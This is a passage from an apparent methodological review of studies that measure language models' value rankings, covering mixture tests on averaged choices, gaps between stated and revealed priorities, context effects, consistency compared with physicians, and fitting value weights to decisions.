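Wasson and colleagues next averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 choice sets. Four of the five models now passed both the weak standard and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, though it had failed the test on each of the 12 sets separately.

This is because an average of several mixtures of orders is always another mixture of orders. Averaging can therefore turn failures on this test into a pass, but if all the results pass, so does their average. However, averaging can either create or destroy agreement with a single order.

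In Wasson and colleagues' detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth severity set, under both orders of presentation. Their conclusion that the averaged rankings match none of the individual choice sets holds for the other three models but not for GPT-5.2.

Averaging over the two orders of presentation can also be a legitimate way to cancel position bias. Researchers shuffle the items in a ranking task for the same reason. But the averages in this test combine the two orders with six levels of severity, so we can't tell from them how much of the new consistency comes from averaging over each. Averaging only the two orders within each severity set would help separate the two effects, and Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities needed for this.

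The shared ranking may reflect the stories more than the principles, because the models may have recognised which acts people consider worse. Wasson and colleagues caution that people had rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations at every level of severity. Averaging the published human ratings gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. This order agrees with the averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 18 of 21 pairs (own arithmetic).

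A study that collects complete rankings can't run the mixture test, because pairwise results from rankings are always a mixture of orders.

### Whether stated priorities predict choices

Suppose a model does rank values in a stable order. It may still choose differently when the values conflict in a concrete case.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated and revealed priorities among 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. They measured stated priorities by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more, using 1,200 questions in five wordings. They measured revealed priorities by giving the models AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 invented dilemmas with two possible actions each. Another model labelled the values behind each action, and a rating formula ranked the values by how often the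 chosen actions supported them.

The rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about values by name but first in their choices. This gap alone lowers each correlation by 0.25. With only 16 values, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.5 to differ clearly from zero, so the figures suggest no relationship rather than an inverse one (own arithmetic).

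Unstable answers don't fully explain the mismatch. Chiu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Stated priorities scored 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Claude across the five wordings. Revealed priorities scored 0.69 and 0.76 across five settings, such as healthcare and education. The labels could explain part of the mismatch, because an action labelled "privacy" may also be the lawful or cautious one, and the model may have chosen it for that reason.

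*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link in a larger comparison. It tested 35 configurations of language models on 5,144 situations, including the 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs in both orders, and wrote a free-form answer.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and ten met every requirement for a reliable result across the four sources of situations. The median configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. This percentage was calculated for this report from the published effect.

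Chiu and colleagues asked about values in the abstract, while Chetvergov and colleagues asked for ratings of the same responses that were later compared with each other. This probably explains much of the difference between their results. If so, Park's rankings, which concern specific requests in specific decisions, should predict choices better than a ranking of abstract themes such as "social good", though Park's experiment doesn't test this.

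Models' ratings and choices agree less with their free-text answers than with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model's answers expressed ten broad values. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. Some of the drop may come from the scoring software, because its main method detected a value in only 53% of the free-text answers. Given these gaps, Chetvergov and colleagues don't claim that any model has a single value profile across the three tasks.

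Models can also choose consistently without any stable ranking of values. In a separate test, all 17 qualifying configurations preferred their own earlier answer to the alternatives, often even when the values detected in that answer differed from those in their other choices.

Asking a model to order its priorities as it writes doesn't remove the problem. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, told small open models to present arguments for their most preferred values first. That order correlated only weakly with the values behind the same models' short decisions, and it changed when the prompt asked for 5 arguments instead of 10 or 20. Further training improved consistency modestly.

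### How the task changes the priorities

A ranking that predicts a model's choices in one setting may not predict them in another. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models. They gave the models the same choices with no stated task and during the writing of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

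In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The overall rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

The high overall correlation comes partly from easy comparisons, such as saving a life versus owing money. Rankings within a category were less stable. For the human-life outcomes, Qwen3-30B's rankings in the two most different contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. A list of stakeholders probably resembles one of these categories more than the full list of 50, because all the stakeholders have plausible claims.

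The relative sizes of the preferences changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues estimated a utility for each outcome in each context and calculated the ratio of utilities for every pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread must be noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true ratio is the same in every context. But the spread is still a reason not to read much into a claim that one stakeholder matters twice as much as another.

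A second experiment, on preferences between countries, shows more clearly how context compares with noise. Changing the context significantly shifted the choices of Llama 3.3 70B in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

A prompt with no stated task is itself a context, and not necessarily a typical one. In the country experiment, all five models favoured richer countries more under the neutral prompt than they did on average across the five contexts. These findings make it harder to treat rankings from a neutral prompt as a model's prior, meaning its preferences before any context affects them. A study for a company that drafts board papers with a model should therefore collect rankings while the model is drafting board papers.

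### When the ranking is what the user wants

One reply is that a default ranking matters even if it reveals no deeper preference, because a manager who asks a model to rank five stakeholders may act on the answer. The researcher then only needs to predict how the model will answer similar questions from other managers.

People do ask models such questions. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. All three models favoured options that served exploration and growth over those that served benevolence and connection. Chen and colleagues worry that many people could receive advice with the same slant.

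Models' consistency makes this worry more serious. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to decide 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Twenty-five physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. A patient may therefore hear a different view from a second doctor, but usually won't get one by asking the same model again.

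This reply justifies measuring default rankings, but a manager sees one ranking, not an average of 50. The frequency of each complete ranking and each item's top-choice share therefore describe the manager's experience better than Borda weights do. The forecast holds only for requests like those in the study.

### Inferring weights from decisions

A researcher who cares about decisions can estimate weights directly from them. Chandak and colleagues did this for four values in medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (helping the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For each dilemma, annotators recorded whether each option promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) each value. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient against their will promoted beneficence and nonmaleficence but violated autonomy and justice.

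Let Δ be the first option's score on a value minus the second option's. The method finds the four weights w that best predict the model's decisions:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄.

These weights can be negative and don't sum to one. Chandak and colleagues turn them into shares by calculating exp(w/T) for each value's weight w and dividing by the total. The constant T controls how unequal the shares look and is unrelated to the temperature used to sample text. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With the study's T of 0.262, the top value gets a share of 0.52. Doubling T lowers that share to 0.38 but leaves the order of the values unchanged (own arithmetic).

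So this method has a version of the points problem too. Chandak and colleagues chose T by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and finding the value that best recovered them. As with the simulations of surrogate weights, the best value depends partly on how the researchers sampled those priorities.

The results also depend on how the options are labelled. When physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, the complete order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top value stayed the same for 6. If the orders were random, we would expect about 0.5 complete matches and 3 matching top values (own arithmetic). The agreement is better than chance but too fragile to support a claim about one model's exact priorities.

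Comparisons between models and physicians depended less on the choice of labels. Ranking the 12 models by their distance from the physicians' priorities gave similar orders with both sets of labels (Kendall's tau of 0.79). With the original labels, autonomy's share was 6% to 13% for four models and 44% for the physicians as a group.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler measure. For each of four broad values, they calculate how often the model chooses it over each of the other three, then average the three rates. This average is the probability that the model chooses the value over a random one of the other three, so it converts directly to a zero-based Borda weight.

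Weights fitted to a model's decisions also need to be tested on new decisions. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, gave models thousands of questions that each set two values against each other. He fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to 90% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The strengths predicted the winning value 88% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would score 50%. The rankings alone would not show this difference, because the method gives a complete ranking of values for both models.

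### Which claims the evidence supports

Chetvergov and colleagues propose that researchers limit each claim to the task that produced the evidence and make broader claims only after testing the link between tasks. For studies of priorities, the rule would look something like this.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rankings under one prompt | How the model tends to rank these items when asked this way | How it will decide when the items conflict |
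| Rankings in several contexts | Which priorities hold across those contexts | That they hold in every use |
| Separate pairwise judgements in both orders | Whether one order fits the judgements | That the model weighed the values to reach them |
| Ratings and choices on the same options | Whether the ratings predict those choices | That free text expresses the same values |
| Decisions with labelled values | Which labelled values best predict the decisions | That the values caused the decisions |
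| Values detected in free text | Which values a particular scoring method finds | Priorities independent of that method |

Park's eight decisions would be good for testing whether rankings predict choices. After collecting the rankings, a researcher could describe the same situations again and make the model grant either the shareholders' request or the customers', listing the two requests in random order. If rankings predict choices, a model that ranks customers above shareholders in 70% of runs should grant the customers' request about 70% of the time. With 50 rankings and 50 choices for a decision, only a gap of at least about 18 percentage points would be clear evidence of a mismatch, but pooling all eight decisions would reduce that threshold to about 6 or 7 points (own arithmetic).
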